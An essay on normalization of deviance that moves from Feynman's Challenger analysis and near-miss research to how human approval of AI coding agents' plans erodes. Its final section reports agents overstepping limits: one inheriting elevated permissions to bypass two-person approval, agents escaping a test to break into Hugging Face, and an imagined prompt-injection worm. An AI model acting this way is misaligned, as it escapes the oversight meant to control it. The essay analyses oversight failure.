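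Feynman argued that NASA could have checked its risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 without waiting for a loss. If the estimate was right, flights should have been uneventful. If the risk was much higher, NASA should have seen troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of flights, and it had. NASA officials said that statistics from unmanned rockets did not apply, because with a crew aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be. He also noted that they rejected historical failure rates but then cited NASA's history of success.

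Part of the problem was that NASA preferred engineering judgment to numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything." But people can use the same words for very different risks. When the National Academies examined a ranking scheme that NASA proposed after the accident, they found that "very unlikely" could mean something like 1 in 100 for a part without a backup and 1 in a million for a part with one.

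Feynman's best-known comparison is with Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next." It works well against the argument that a risk is acceptable because an earlier flight survived it. But a player who knows that one chamber in six is loaded learns nothing about the odds by surviving, while NASA did not know its odds and could learn something about them from safe flights. Twenty-four safe flights made odds as bad as one in six very unlikely, since a player who spins the cylinder before each turn has only a 1.3 percent chance of surviving 24 turns. The comparison fits better if someone may be adding bullets between turns, as NASA in effect did when it launched in colder weather.

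Feynman's objection to the term "safety factor" is stronger. After the cold flight 51-C, officials noted that gas had eroded a ring a third of the way to its centre, while in tests a ring failed only when cut all the way to the centre. They called this "a safety factor of three." Feynman explained that engineers use a safety factor to allow for unexpected loads or flaws while the structure works as designed. If a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load cracks under the expected load, the design has failed and "there was no safety factor at all," even if the crack goes only a third of the way through the beam.

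Engineers do sometimes tolerate cracks in a bridge. The uncracked part of a beam still has strength, and an inspector who knows how fast the crack grows can decide how long the bridge may stay open. Officials could not predict O-ring erosion in this way. It varied from flight to flight for reasons they did not fully understand, and earlier results did not guarantee that the next jet of gas would stop at the same depth.

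Feynman found a similar shift in the main engines. NASA began with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify, and later applied the rule to individual parts. Then inspectors found cracks in the turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. It defended the limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two others that had run at least that long had a total of 17 cracked blades. The last inspection to find no cracks had been at 1,100 seconds, so the first crack might have formed well before 1,375.

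Finally, NASA stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a blade that broke completely. By that definition, no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that it might be safe to treat cracks as a maintenance problem, since three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades that did not break, but he doubted that NASA knew enough about how cracks grow to rely on this. He estimated that the failure rate for the whole vehicle was "of the order of a percent," and admitted that it was hard to be more precise.

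### Could statistics have predicted the danger of cold?

The flight record contained more information about cold than anyone used on the eve of the launch. The flight list in the online textbook chapter *Case study: The Challenger disaster* allows a simple check. If temperature had no effect, the seven flights with field-joint damage should be scattered at random among the 23 with recovered boosters. The chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven is

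7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 = 0.4 percent.

This calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between the four coldest flights and the rest was chosen with the results already known. Still, anyone with the complete list of temperatures could have done the calculation by hand.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) carried out the best-known full analysis in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, which the University of Waterloo has used to teach students the danger of assessing a trend from part of the data. They used only the 23 flights before the accident and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for events that either happen or don't. In its simplest form, with p as the chance of damage to a ring and t as the joint temperature, the model is

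ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + βt.

The left side can take any value, even though p stays between 0 and 1. If β is negative, damage becomes more likely as the joint gets colder. The analysts choose the α and β that make the observed pattern of damage most probable. Dalal and his colleagues found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They estimated at least a 13 percent risk of catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. They also expressed their uncertainty as a distribution of possible risks at 31°F, with a mean of at least 16 percent.

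No earlier flight had ended in catastrophe, so the step from damage to disaster needed further assumptions. The worked example by the National Academies uses the same kind of model and shows where they enter. It estimates the risk of losing the Shuttle through a field joint at 31°F in four steps:

1. The chance that gas erodes a given primary ring is 95 percent, with a 90 percent interval from about 50 to 100 percent.
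2. If the ring erodes, the chance that gas also blows past it is 29 percent, from seven of 24 eroded rings in field and nozzle joints.
3. If both happen, the chance that the secondary ring erodes is 29 percent, from two cases in seven.
4. If the secondary ring erodes, the chance that it fails is unknown, because none ever had.

Multiplying the first three figures gives 7.9 percent per joint, and the analyst must then multiply this by the unknown fourth. If an eroded secondary ring fails one time in four, the risk for all six joints is about 11 percent, with an interval of 1 to 12 percent. If it always fails, the risk is about 39 percent. This decisive fourth figure has to come from engineering knowledge of whether a cold secondary ring can keep a joint sealed as it opens. The National Academies used the example only to illustrate the method, but it shows that analysts could estimate damage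 from the flight data and had to rely on judgment for the final failure.

The model in this example also included leak-check pressure as a possible cause of field-joint erosion, but pressure had no significant effect after accounting for temperature. This supports temperature as the better explanation for erosion in the type of joint whose failure destroyed Challenger. The leak check may still have contributed to damage in the nozzle joint, where damage rose steeply with pressure.

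Critics have focused on the 22-degree gap between the coldest earlier flight and the forecast launch temperature. Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal (1991) had already discussed the difficulty in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data*. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call predicting across this gap an "enormous extrapolation" and consider logistic regression inherently deficient for it. They propose a model that includes expert judgment about how strongly cold affects the rings. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, explains that more careful fitting cannot solve the problem because several curves may agree between 53 and 81°F but diverge below 53°F, where there are no flights to test them against. He suggests that decision-makers choose a curve according to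 how pessimistic they want to be.

Small differences in the data also change the estimated risk. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident counted erosion, blow-by and excessive heating as damage, while the National Academies' 95 percent figure covers erosion alone. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two textbook versions of the data. The fitted chance of damage to each ring at 31°F is about 82 percent with the version that matches the original article and 99 percent with the other.

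These criticisms weaken the 13 percent figure much more than they weaken the case for waiting. The existing data showed more damage in colder joints, and none of the critics offers evidence that the trend would reverse below 53°F. To justify the launch, NASA needed a reason to believe that a joint would seal at 31°F, and uncertainty about the curve was not such a reason. Dalal and his colleagues did have the advantage of knowing which joint had failed and that cold was the suspected cause. An analyst in 1985 would have had to identify temperature among several possible causes, although Thiokol had already named it after 51-C.

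### When is it reasonable to accept damage?

An organisation cannot stop work at every surprise, and some anomalies are harmless. Accepting an anomaly is reasonable if engineers understand what causes the damage, predicted how severe it could get before seeing the next case, and measured the remaining margin against the way the part would fail. A run of successes can support these judgments but can't replace them.

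In 1986 the Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but Feynman reports that it was considering a rule along these lines, which would give engines credit for the time between a crack and a fracture. This would require careful analysis, established models, thoroughly tested materials and conditions within a known range. The Shuttle's main engine met none of these requirements.

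The O-ring erosion model does poorly on understanding. The modellers used reasonable physics to calculate the heat where a jet of gas struck the ring. They then estimated how much rubber that heat would remove by fitting a curve to data from a similar material, with erosion rising as the heat to the power 0.58. Some of the data points were twice the value the curve predicted, and others were half. Actual erosion of twice the prediction was therefore quite possible, even before allowing for the strength of the jet, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty. With that much scatter, the 1984 margin of about 5.5 percent between the predicted erosion and the erosion a ring had survived in tests provided very little assurance.

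The model's predictions had a mixed record. Thiokol set its limit in 1984, after it had already seen the deepest field-joint erosion, so the limit's agreement with that case proved nothing. Later field-joint erosion did stay below the limit, which counts in the model's favour. But when erosion in the nozzle joint on 51-B exceeded it, engineers said the model didn't cover that case. To exclude such cases, users have to be able to tell beforehand which rings the model covers, and nobody could look at a stacked booster and know which rings would seal on time.

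NASA's computer specialists had a stricter approach to surprises. According to Feynman, an independent group tested the Shuttle's flight software as if it were a customer, and staff treated any error it found as very serious and studied its origin. They judged the software only by these tests, so a safe flight did not excuse an error. He saw no sign in their work of the gradual lowering of standards that he found in the boosters and engines. Software is easier to test before launch than a booster joint, but tracing each surprise to its source did not depend on easy testing. For the boosters, the equivalent was the written rationale for keeping a critical part. The National Academies found that NASA used this rationale to justify the design "as is," with little emphasis on ways to remove the hazard.

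The clearest flaw in the margin argument is that it was based on how much rubber a ring lost, when the danger in cold weather was that the ring would seal too late. The relevant margin was therefore the time available to seal, and Thiokol's own bench tests had already suggested that a cold ring could exceed it.

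## Do other people and industries judge survived anomalies the same way?

The people who kept accepting burned O-rings had deadlines, contracts and years of shared analysis. Researchers have since asked people with none of these to make similar judgments, and many also found a near miss reassuring. It is harder to tell whether whole industries come to accept anomalies as NASA did, because most of the evidence comes from organisations studied after an accident.

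### Rating a lucky manager

Catherine Tinsley and Robin Dillon, who study risk at Georgetown University's business school, have run many of the experiments on near misses. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but by luck did not. The definition excludes last-minute heroics, because skill rather than luck prevents the harm in those cases.

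In the earlier paper *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Because he was short of time, he had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft survived because of how it happened to be aligned with the sun. A third group read that the flaw destroyed the mission.

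Participants rated the lucky manager much the same as the successful one, and both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed. That pattern is hard to defend. Someone who judges only decisions should rate all three alike, since they made the same choices. Someone who also considers what the flight revealed should rate the lucky manager below the successful one, because the flaw he ignored turned out to be real. The participants instead grouped the managers by whether the mission survived, and the NASA staff did so too, despite their experience.

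The contrast with failure is the firmer result. Participants may have seen a modest difference between luck and success despite the similar ratings, since an experiment with small groups can miss one.

In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley showed every participant the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

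Dillon and Tinsley found that people with near-miss information felt less at risk but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. They considered whether people had reasonably taken survival as some evidence that the danger was smaller than feared, and concluded that this did not explain the result. If the same thing happens on a review board, members can grow more comfortable with a risk even though the estimate on the chart hasn't changed.

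### Two ways to read an escape

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that how reassuring a near miss is depends on whether people think of it as a disaster that did not happen or as one that almost did. They tested this with three decisions: whether a household should evacuate before a hurricane, whether to take a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and how to run a deep-water oil rig with a storm approaching. The participants differed in how much real experience they had of such hazards.

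People who saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the next danger and did less to protect themselves. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions than the first group. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, calls the first kind of event a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. According to its summary of the research, people take about as many precautions after a vulnerable near miss as they would have taken with no information. If so, a frightening escape would remove the false comfort but not make people more careful than before.

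After the cold flight 51-C, Thiokol's official analysis treated the O-ring damage as evidence that the joint was resilient, while Boisjoly saw the same damage and worried about how close the joint had come to leaking.

These experiments test only one step of the process Vaughan described. Each participant reads a scenario and gives a single rating or makes a single choice. Participants don't have to defend an earlier decision in front of colleagues, and no standard shifts from one flight to the next. The results therefore make it plausible that each survived flight made NASA a little less cautious, but they can't show that these small changes add up over years.

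The results also come largely from one group of collaborators, and replication by an unconnected team would strengthen them. The group's own follow-up studies suggest that the tendency can change. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) found that MBA students, NASA managers and contractors judged near misses more critically after reading certain messages from the organisation.

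### Outside the laboratory

Some field data on near misses come from NASA. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2013 study in which Dillon and three co-authors charted the anomalies that Shuttle staff reported before and after each of the two accidents. Staff reported far more anomalies on early missions than on the missions shortly before each disaster. Dillon and her co-authors think staff had stopped reporting familiar problems rather than solved them.

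A falling count of anomaly reports can't by itself establish that people have come to accept the anomalies, because the count would also fall if engineers were steadily fixing faults. The written record shows that O-ring damage continued after Mulloy stopped calling it an anomaly, so that fault had not been fixed. Someone would have to check each of the hundreds of other items in such a count to see whether it was fixed or accepted.

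Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, who worked with Dillon and Tinsley on several papers, found that NASA's recognition of near misses improved when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley also studied whether American airlines had fewer accidents after a near miss, using records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or another company's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. According to Newswise, Madsen said that events people consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks." He advised airlines to look at events that the industry once found unacceptable but that now happen so often that people accept them as normal.

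This agrees with the hurricane and oil-rig experiments, where people also responded only if they could see how close the disaster had been. But the two kinds of study measure slightly different things. Georgetown McDonough, the business school's news service, quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of an incident as any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected" safety, which includes events in which luck played little part. An advantage of the airline data is that they follow companies through ordinary years as well as bad ones.

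### Thirty-three studies

Sedlar and colleagues made the broadest attempt to find out whether other industries normalize deviance. In February 2021 they searched four databases for the phrases "normalization of deviance" and "normalization of risk" and found 147 papers after removing duplicates. They kept those about safety in high-risk industries and dropped four that discussed only the Shuttle accidents, so that NASA's case would not dominate. They also dropped 20 because they could not get the full text. That left 33 papers: 14 on healthcare, nine on energy and the process industries, and ten on rail, aviation, firefighting, food processing and industry in general.

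Sedlar and colleagues used these papers to describe a cycle. Someone departs from a procedure, usually to save time or meet a target. Nothing bad happens, so the departure seems less risky, becomes routine, and serves as the baseline for the next departure. Pressure to produce, badly designed procedures, leadership and workplace culture speed up the cycle. It stops only if someone responds to a warning or there is an accident.

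Train drivers changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster, and on some routes they now drive under warning signals for the whole journey. Experienced pilots reported growing used to bad weather and took more risks in it than less experienced pilots did.

*What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a separate interview study, includes a healthcare example. A hospital interviewee had discussed a safety incident with clinicians, one of whom said that when he first arrived, he found the hospital's process for requesting and obtaining blood for transfusion looser than in other places he had worked. He said that after a while, people come to accept that this is how things are done there. He noticed the difference at first because he still had another hospital's standard in mind, but he stopped noticing it as he settled in.

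The 33 papers are weak evidence for how common normalization of deviance is. Sedlar and colleagues searched for that term, so they found authors who already believed they had seen it. An author who looked for drift in a refinery and found none would have had little reason to publish under that title. Most of the papers discuss ideas or reinterpret existing accident reports. The review counts 21 papers that used second-hand data and 13 others, seven of them case studies, which adds up to 34 papers instead of 33. A single researcher did the coding, and the team did not grade the papers for quality because, they said, the usual tools don't suit conceptual work. They describe their model as preliminary and untested.

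The evidence in the review varies by industry. Growing used to risk, which Sedlar and colleagues put at the centre of their model, appears in eight of the nine energy and process papers but only three of the 14 healthcare papers, and in 16 of the 33 papers overall. Production pressure appears much more often in the healthcare papers, in 11 of the 14. These figures count the subjects that authors chose to discuss, so they can't show whether nurses are less prone than refinery workers to grow used to danger. The only paper on nuclear power was conceptual. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the review's findings in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* when they cite it as "consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector examined."

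Sedlar and colleagues also use the term in its looser sense, mostly to describe people departing from standard procedures, so much of what they collected fits other theories of drift better than Vaughan's.

### Rasmussen, Snook and Dekker

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained drift in a 1997 paper without relying on anomalies or review boards. He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, and there is usually no equally steady pressure in the other direction.

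People may not notice how close they are, especially in a system with several layers of protection, because breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. As Sedlar and colleagues note, Rasmussen also warned against mistaking reliability for safety. The train drivers who reinterpreted their signals fit his account well, because nobody had to meet and approve the new reading. Vaughan's theory, by contrast, explains how people who notice a danger and meet to review it still end up accepting it.

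In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an American army officer and organisation scholar, blamed the accident on "practical drift," the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for the whole operation, and each unit then adapts those that don't suit its work. The changes do no harm as long as the units rarely depend on one another. But when they suddenly have to coordinate, each unit assumes that the others are still following the written rules.

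In Snook's account, there may be no warning signal for anyone to misjudge. Each unit's practice works locally, and the danger comes from the mismatch between units. An investigator would find that mismatch by comparing what people do with what the manual says. The same comparison would have revealed little about the O-ring reviews, where most of the required paperwork was in order.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, holds the view closest to Vaughan's. In *Drift into Failure* (2011), he describes organisations that reach disaster through a long series of small, sensible-looking adaptations. Barkett and colleagues summarise his view as saying that competitive pressure moves the organisation towards the limit of safe operation, and each adaptation makes the next easier to justify.

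One of Dekker's cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000, killing all 88 people aboard, after a screw mechanism in the tail wore out. The interval for greasing that mechanism had grown from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550, through extensions that each looked modest compared with the previous interval. The reference standard shifted as it had in the O-ring case. Dekker gives less weight than Vaughan to any one group's shared beliefs, and more to how manufacturers, airlines and regulators each make changes that seem reasonable from their own positions. The greasing interval also grew without the kind of recurring, visible damage that NASA's engineers had to explain away.

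All three theories have the same problem as Vaughan's. They were developed by working backwards from accidents, and an investigator who does that will nearly always find a series of small steps.

### The missing comparison group

Studying only accidents cannot show whether accepting anomalies makes an accident more likely. Imagine 1,000 chemical plants, 20 of which have had a disaster, and suppose that all 20 had accepted anomalies beforehand. If the other 980 plants accepted anomalies too, only 2 percent of the plants with the habit had a disaster, and an inspector could not use the habit to tell which plants are in danger. If just 80 of the others accepted anomalies, the rate is 20 percent, and the plants without the habit had no disasters. A researcher who visits only the 20 disaster sites cannot tell these two cases apart. NASA's managers made a similar mistake on the eve of the Challenger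 launch when they compared the temperatures of damaged flights and left out the undamaged ones.

Much of the best-known evidence comes from studying disasters after they happened. In the Harvard Business Review article *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen reported that several near misses had preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a paper on drift in healthcare, calls it a "seemingly universal truth" that investigators find early warning signals after major accidents. Both statements can be true even if near misses and warning signals are just as common where no accident follows.

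Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own case studies of Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They chose the three for their unusually full records, and say the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also note that investigators can demand an organisation's internal papers after a disaster, but organisations without a disaster seldom release theirs.

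Some of those organisations will have been right to accept anomalies. Sedlar and colleagues cite Bogard and three co-authors, who observe that shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely lead to serious safety problems and often help a company meet its goals. A standard can also be too strict to begin with. Larry Heimann, another author in the review, distinguishes two errors: doing something that causes a failure, and keeping up precautions that cost money and prevent nothing. He thinks organisations usually begin by guarding against the first error, have few accidents, and then turn to the second. Some of the precautions they then drop are useless. In a hospital, a needless precaution can do harm by delaying treatment.

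Researchers therefore know a good deal about accepted anomalies that ended in disaster, but very little about those that engineers correctly judged harmless. Vaughan's book on air traffic control adds an organisation that usually succeeds, but a single case can't show how often accepted anomalies end in disaster. The airline study comes closer because it includes companies that had no accidents, but it measures whether airlines improved after an incident, not whether they had lowered a standard.

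To measure how often drift ends in disaster, researchers would have to choose organisations before the outcome was known, record every anomaly they accepted, and follow them for years. The sample would need to be large because serious accidents are so rare. The researchers would also have to decide whether to calculate the rate per accepted anomaly or per organisation, since the two could differ enormously. The Shuttle program, for example, accepted anomalies on many parts, but only two of those anomalies led to the loss of a vehicle.

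## How could repeated approval of AI-made plans drift?

People who approve the work of AI agents make a decision much like the one NASA's reviewers made before each flight. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, running a command and checking the result before going on to the next step. Programmers use agents to write and change software. This section considers agents that first produce a plan, which a person approves or sends back.

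In the fictional example below, a reviewer at an online shop has two rules for an AI agent's plans. Every change has to pass all the tests before customers see it, and the agent may work only on its own project's files. Each step in the example would look ordinary at the time.

1. The agent proposes a correction to the date on invoices. The plan leaves out the payment tests because the test server is down. The reviewer notices, writes "does not affect payments" and approves it. She also opens a ticket saying that no other plan may skip these tests until someone repairs the server. The change works.
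2. The server is still down the next day. She lets two more plans through without the tests, since the first did no harm.
3. A later plan alters code that the payment page also uses. Her original reason no longer applies, but the team has now released a dozen changes without these tests and had no trouble, so she cites that instead.
4. The agent requests permission to read the live customer database in order to check a date format. She grants it and forgets to withdraw it. A week later, another plan involves correcting a customer's record, and permission to write to the database seems a small addition.
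5. A colleague clears out old tickets and closes the one about the server, because nobody has mentioned it for weeks.
6. The reviewer is approving the same kinds of request many times a day, so she changes a setting to let them through automatically. They now have a standing approval, and later plans of the same kind go ahead without review.

Until the last step, she read every plan and had a reason for every exception. On the first day, she would probably have refused to let an agent change customer records without tests or review. She never faced that choice, because she compared each plan with the last one she had accepted.

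### The counterparts at NASA

Most of these steps resemble something in the O-ring record. The two empty cells mark steps with no NASA counterpart.

| In the online shop | At NASA |
|---|---|
| All tests must pass, and the agent stays within its project | No hot gas should reach the O-rings |
| The reviewer approves a plan without the payment tests and writes down why | Levels II and I waived the rule that the field joint needed a backup, in March 1983 |
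| She bars further plans of this kind until someone repairs the server, then lets them through | Marshall imposed a launch constraint in July 1985, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row |
| A dozen releases without trouble become the reason for the next one | "Within experience base" |
| A colleague closes the ticket while the server is still down | Staff marked the O-ring problem "considered closed" while Thiokol was still working on it |
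| Nobody outside the team looks at the exceptions | Nobody invited a safety representative to the eve-of-launch call |
| The agent gains access to the customer database | |
| Later plans of the same kind go ahead with no review | |

The launch constraint is the closest match, because Mulloy could lift it himself and the head of the readiness review panel didn't know about it, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. An employer may likewise not know about a permission that a programmer saves on her own computer. An independent reviewer might have asked about the constraint, but NASA didn't have one at the decisive moments either. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no safety representative on the eve-of-launch call or on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

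The series includes two kinds of departure. People who skip a test break their own rule, which is normalization of deviance only in the looser sense common in safety training. A request for access that the task does not need is closer to a burned O-ring, because nobody designed or predicted it. A reviewer can easily treat the two alike, since both appear as lines in a plan.

NASA had no equivalent of the standing approval. The field-joint waiver covered every later flight, but a board still held a readiness review before each launch, even in late 1985, and somebody could have objected. A standing approval removes that opportunity, so the approval of AI-made plans can drift further than NASA's reviews did.

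Users can easily turn off the approval step. In *2025*, a review of the year in AI, the software engineer Simon Willison (2025) writes that most coding agents ask the user to confirm almost every action by default. Programmers call the setting that skips confirmation "YOLO mode," for "you only live once." OpenAI's Codex tool accepts "yolo" as a short name for an option whose full name describes it as dangerously bypassing approvals and the sandbox, the isolated environment that limits what an agent can damage.

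Wider access has no counterpart in the O-ring case either, because a rubber seal can't be given more access. The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, is a better comparison. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing first intended its MCAS software to push the aircraft's nose down only in rare situations. During development, Boeing gave the software more authority and let it depend on a single sensor. An assessment of each change found it acceptable.

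Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported failures of AI systems and found 44 in which access or authority given for one purpose had spread to others. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. Public reports cannot show how common this is, but the Kiro case shows that a check can remain in the rules after it has stopped working.

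### An illustration: what 24 approvals can hide

A simple calculation shows how little a reviewer might notice. The numbers are invented. Suppose the first plan has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a serious failure, and the reviewer accepts any plan that is up to 10 percent riskier than the last one she accepted. If every plan uses the full allowance, the risk of plan number k is

p(k) = 0.001 × 1.1^(k − 1).

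The chance that a whole series passes without a failure is the product of each plan's chance of success, (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) and so on. A second reviewer holds to the reference standard. She also allows a 10 percent increase, but always measures it from the original 0.1 percent, so she sends back any plan with a risk above 0.11 percent.

| | Compares with the last accepted plan | Holds to the reference standard |
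|---|---|---|
| Risk of the 24th plan | 0.90% | 0.11% |
| Chance of no failure in plans 1 to 24 | 91.5% | 97.4% |
| Risk of the 48th plan | 8.8% | 0.11% |
| Chance of no failure in plans 25 to 48 | 41% | 97.4% |

After 24 approvals, the first reviewer is accepting about nine times the original risk, yet more than nine in ten such series would have had no failure. Her record will probably look the same as the stricter reviewer's, so a manager who saw only 24 successes and no failures could hardly tell which reviewer it was. As with the Shuttle's 24 flights, a clean record of this length is too short to rule out even a risk of 11 percent, let alone to show a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 percent.

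The difference becomes visible only over the next 24 plans, when the first reviewer is more likely than not to have a failure, although she applies the same rule as before.

Strictness also causes delays, which helps explain why people give it up. The stricter reviewer would send back every plan from the third to the 24th in the first reviewer's series. Together, those 22 plans have only about an 8 percent chance of causing a failure, so her colleagues would see 22 delays that most likely prevented nothing. Whether the delays are worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure would do. They aren't worthwhile to prevent a wrong date on an invoice, but they may be if the shop could lose its customer database.

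The result depends on the size of each step. With steps of 5 percent, the 24th plan is about three times as risky as the first. With steps of 20 percent, it is 66 times as risky, and about a third of the series include a failure by then. The calculation also assumes the drift instead of proving it. No real reviewer can measure a risk of 0.1 percent, so she looks at a skipped test or a new permission and judges whether it seems much worse than last time.

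Most plans would not use the whole allowance, so the risk of a typical plan might stay low while the limit on what the reviewer would accept keeps rising. A clean record then becomes even less informative, because it comes from ordinary plans and the higher limit matters only for unusual ones. NASA's record had the same weakness, since it came from launches in mild weather and gave little evidence about a freezing one.

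### Rehberger's warning and Willison's habits

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in an essay. Willison (2025) quotes its main argument in a blog post of the same title, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that language models do not follow instructions consistently, and that an attacker can make this worse by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model reads (indirect prompt injection). Companies still let a model's output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, and they relax their checks or drop human oversight altogether because "it worked last time." In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

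The last point is stronger for AI agents than it was for the Shuttle. Burned O-rings gave NASA's engineers visible evidence of trouble, but an agent vulnerable to prompt injection may work perfectly until somebody attacks it. Safe flights at least showed that the joint could survive ordinary conditions, while a period without attacks may show only that nobody has tried. Unlike the weather, an attacker can also look for the weakest system and choose when to attack.

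This also makes Rehberger's case less like the one Vaughan described. NASA's boards had a specific anomaly to explain and argued about it in detail, whereas a company that relies on an agent with a known weakness may never have an incident to review. The company can therefore become complacent without reinterpreting any evidence. Willison also uses the looser meaning when he summarises Vaughan's idea as organisations getting away with ignoring safety protocols.

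Willison wrote about his own habits as they drifted. A later blog post, *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, quotes the standard he started with, a "golden rule" that he would not add code to a project unless he could explain exactly what it did to somebody else. On 11 October 2025, Willison (2025) wrote that a key skill might be an intuition for when code does not need close review, and that this felt "deeply uncomfortable." By the end of December he was running agents in YOLO mode "all the time." He wrote that the problem was that this had not gone wrong for him yet.

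In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (May 2026) reported that he no longer reviewed every line that agents wrote, even for software that other people would use. He had previously distinguished sharply between professional work with AI and "vibe coding," in which people accept code without looking at it. He considered vibe coding grossly irresponsible in software for others, because they would suffer from the bugs. The distinction was starting to blur in his own work, and he felt guilty about it.

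Willison made the change because agents had become more reliable. He was confident that they could build a routine component, such as one that looks up data and returns it in a standard format, along with its tests and documentation. He compared this with relying on another team in a large company, where an engineer who uses that team's image-resizing service reads the instructions, tries it out and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. But he saw that the comparison was weak because a human team, unlike an agent, is accountable for its work and has a reputation to protect. He recognised "an element of the normalization of deviance" in his behaviour, since each success without close checking made it more likely that he would trust an agent at the wrong moment.

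Willison's account is only one person's and cannot show how other programmers behave, but it does show that someone can know the concept, apply it to himself and carry on anyway. NASA's engineers knew about the erosion, but there is little sign that they noticed their standard shifting. Willison noticed within months that his own standard had shifted, but he still didn't return to his original rule.

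In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. The worst version he imagined was a worm, a set of hostile instructions that takes over one programmer's agent and then copies itself into the software that programmer publishes. He admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and that it had not happened. That record is too short to prove him wrong, but a forecast is also hard to refute when its author keeps renewing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents made headlines by breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, but they had escaped from a test, so this was not the attack he had described.

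In *Today's Bite Point*, the developer rob137 (2026) sees the same change as a reasonable response to better models. Vendors sometimes added automatic approval reluctantly and did not always document it. He argues that it is becoming standard because models have become extremely reliable at single commands and code changes, and "the calculus changes when the risky thing stops failing." Some people he knows no longer check every small change but wait to review the pull request, the bundle of changes that a programmer submits together.

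Moving a check to a later point doesn't remove it, and a reviewer may understand a change better when she sees all of it at once. But an agent that is reliable at each step can still make mistakes over a long task. If it gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time and errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of making at least one error in 1,000 steps. A later review also can't prevent harm the agent does while working, such as deleting a file or sending out private data.

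### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues apply the concept to the companies that develop AI models. They take four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational failure and argue that all four are at work in AI development:

- **Production pressure.** AI companies compete with one another, and the United States competes with China, so safety work that might delay a release looks like an obstacle.
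- **False assurance from prior success.** Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and each generation of models released without a catastrophe raises the level of risk that seems normal for the next.
- **Structural secrecy.** Safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives, so a concern may not reach the people who decide on a release.
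- **Erosion of independent oversight.** The companies write, carry out and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them, and most of the expertise needed to check them is inside the companies.

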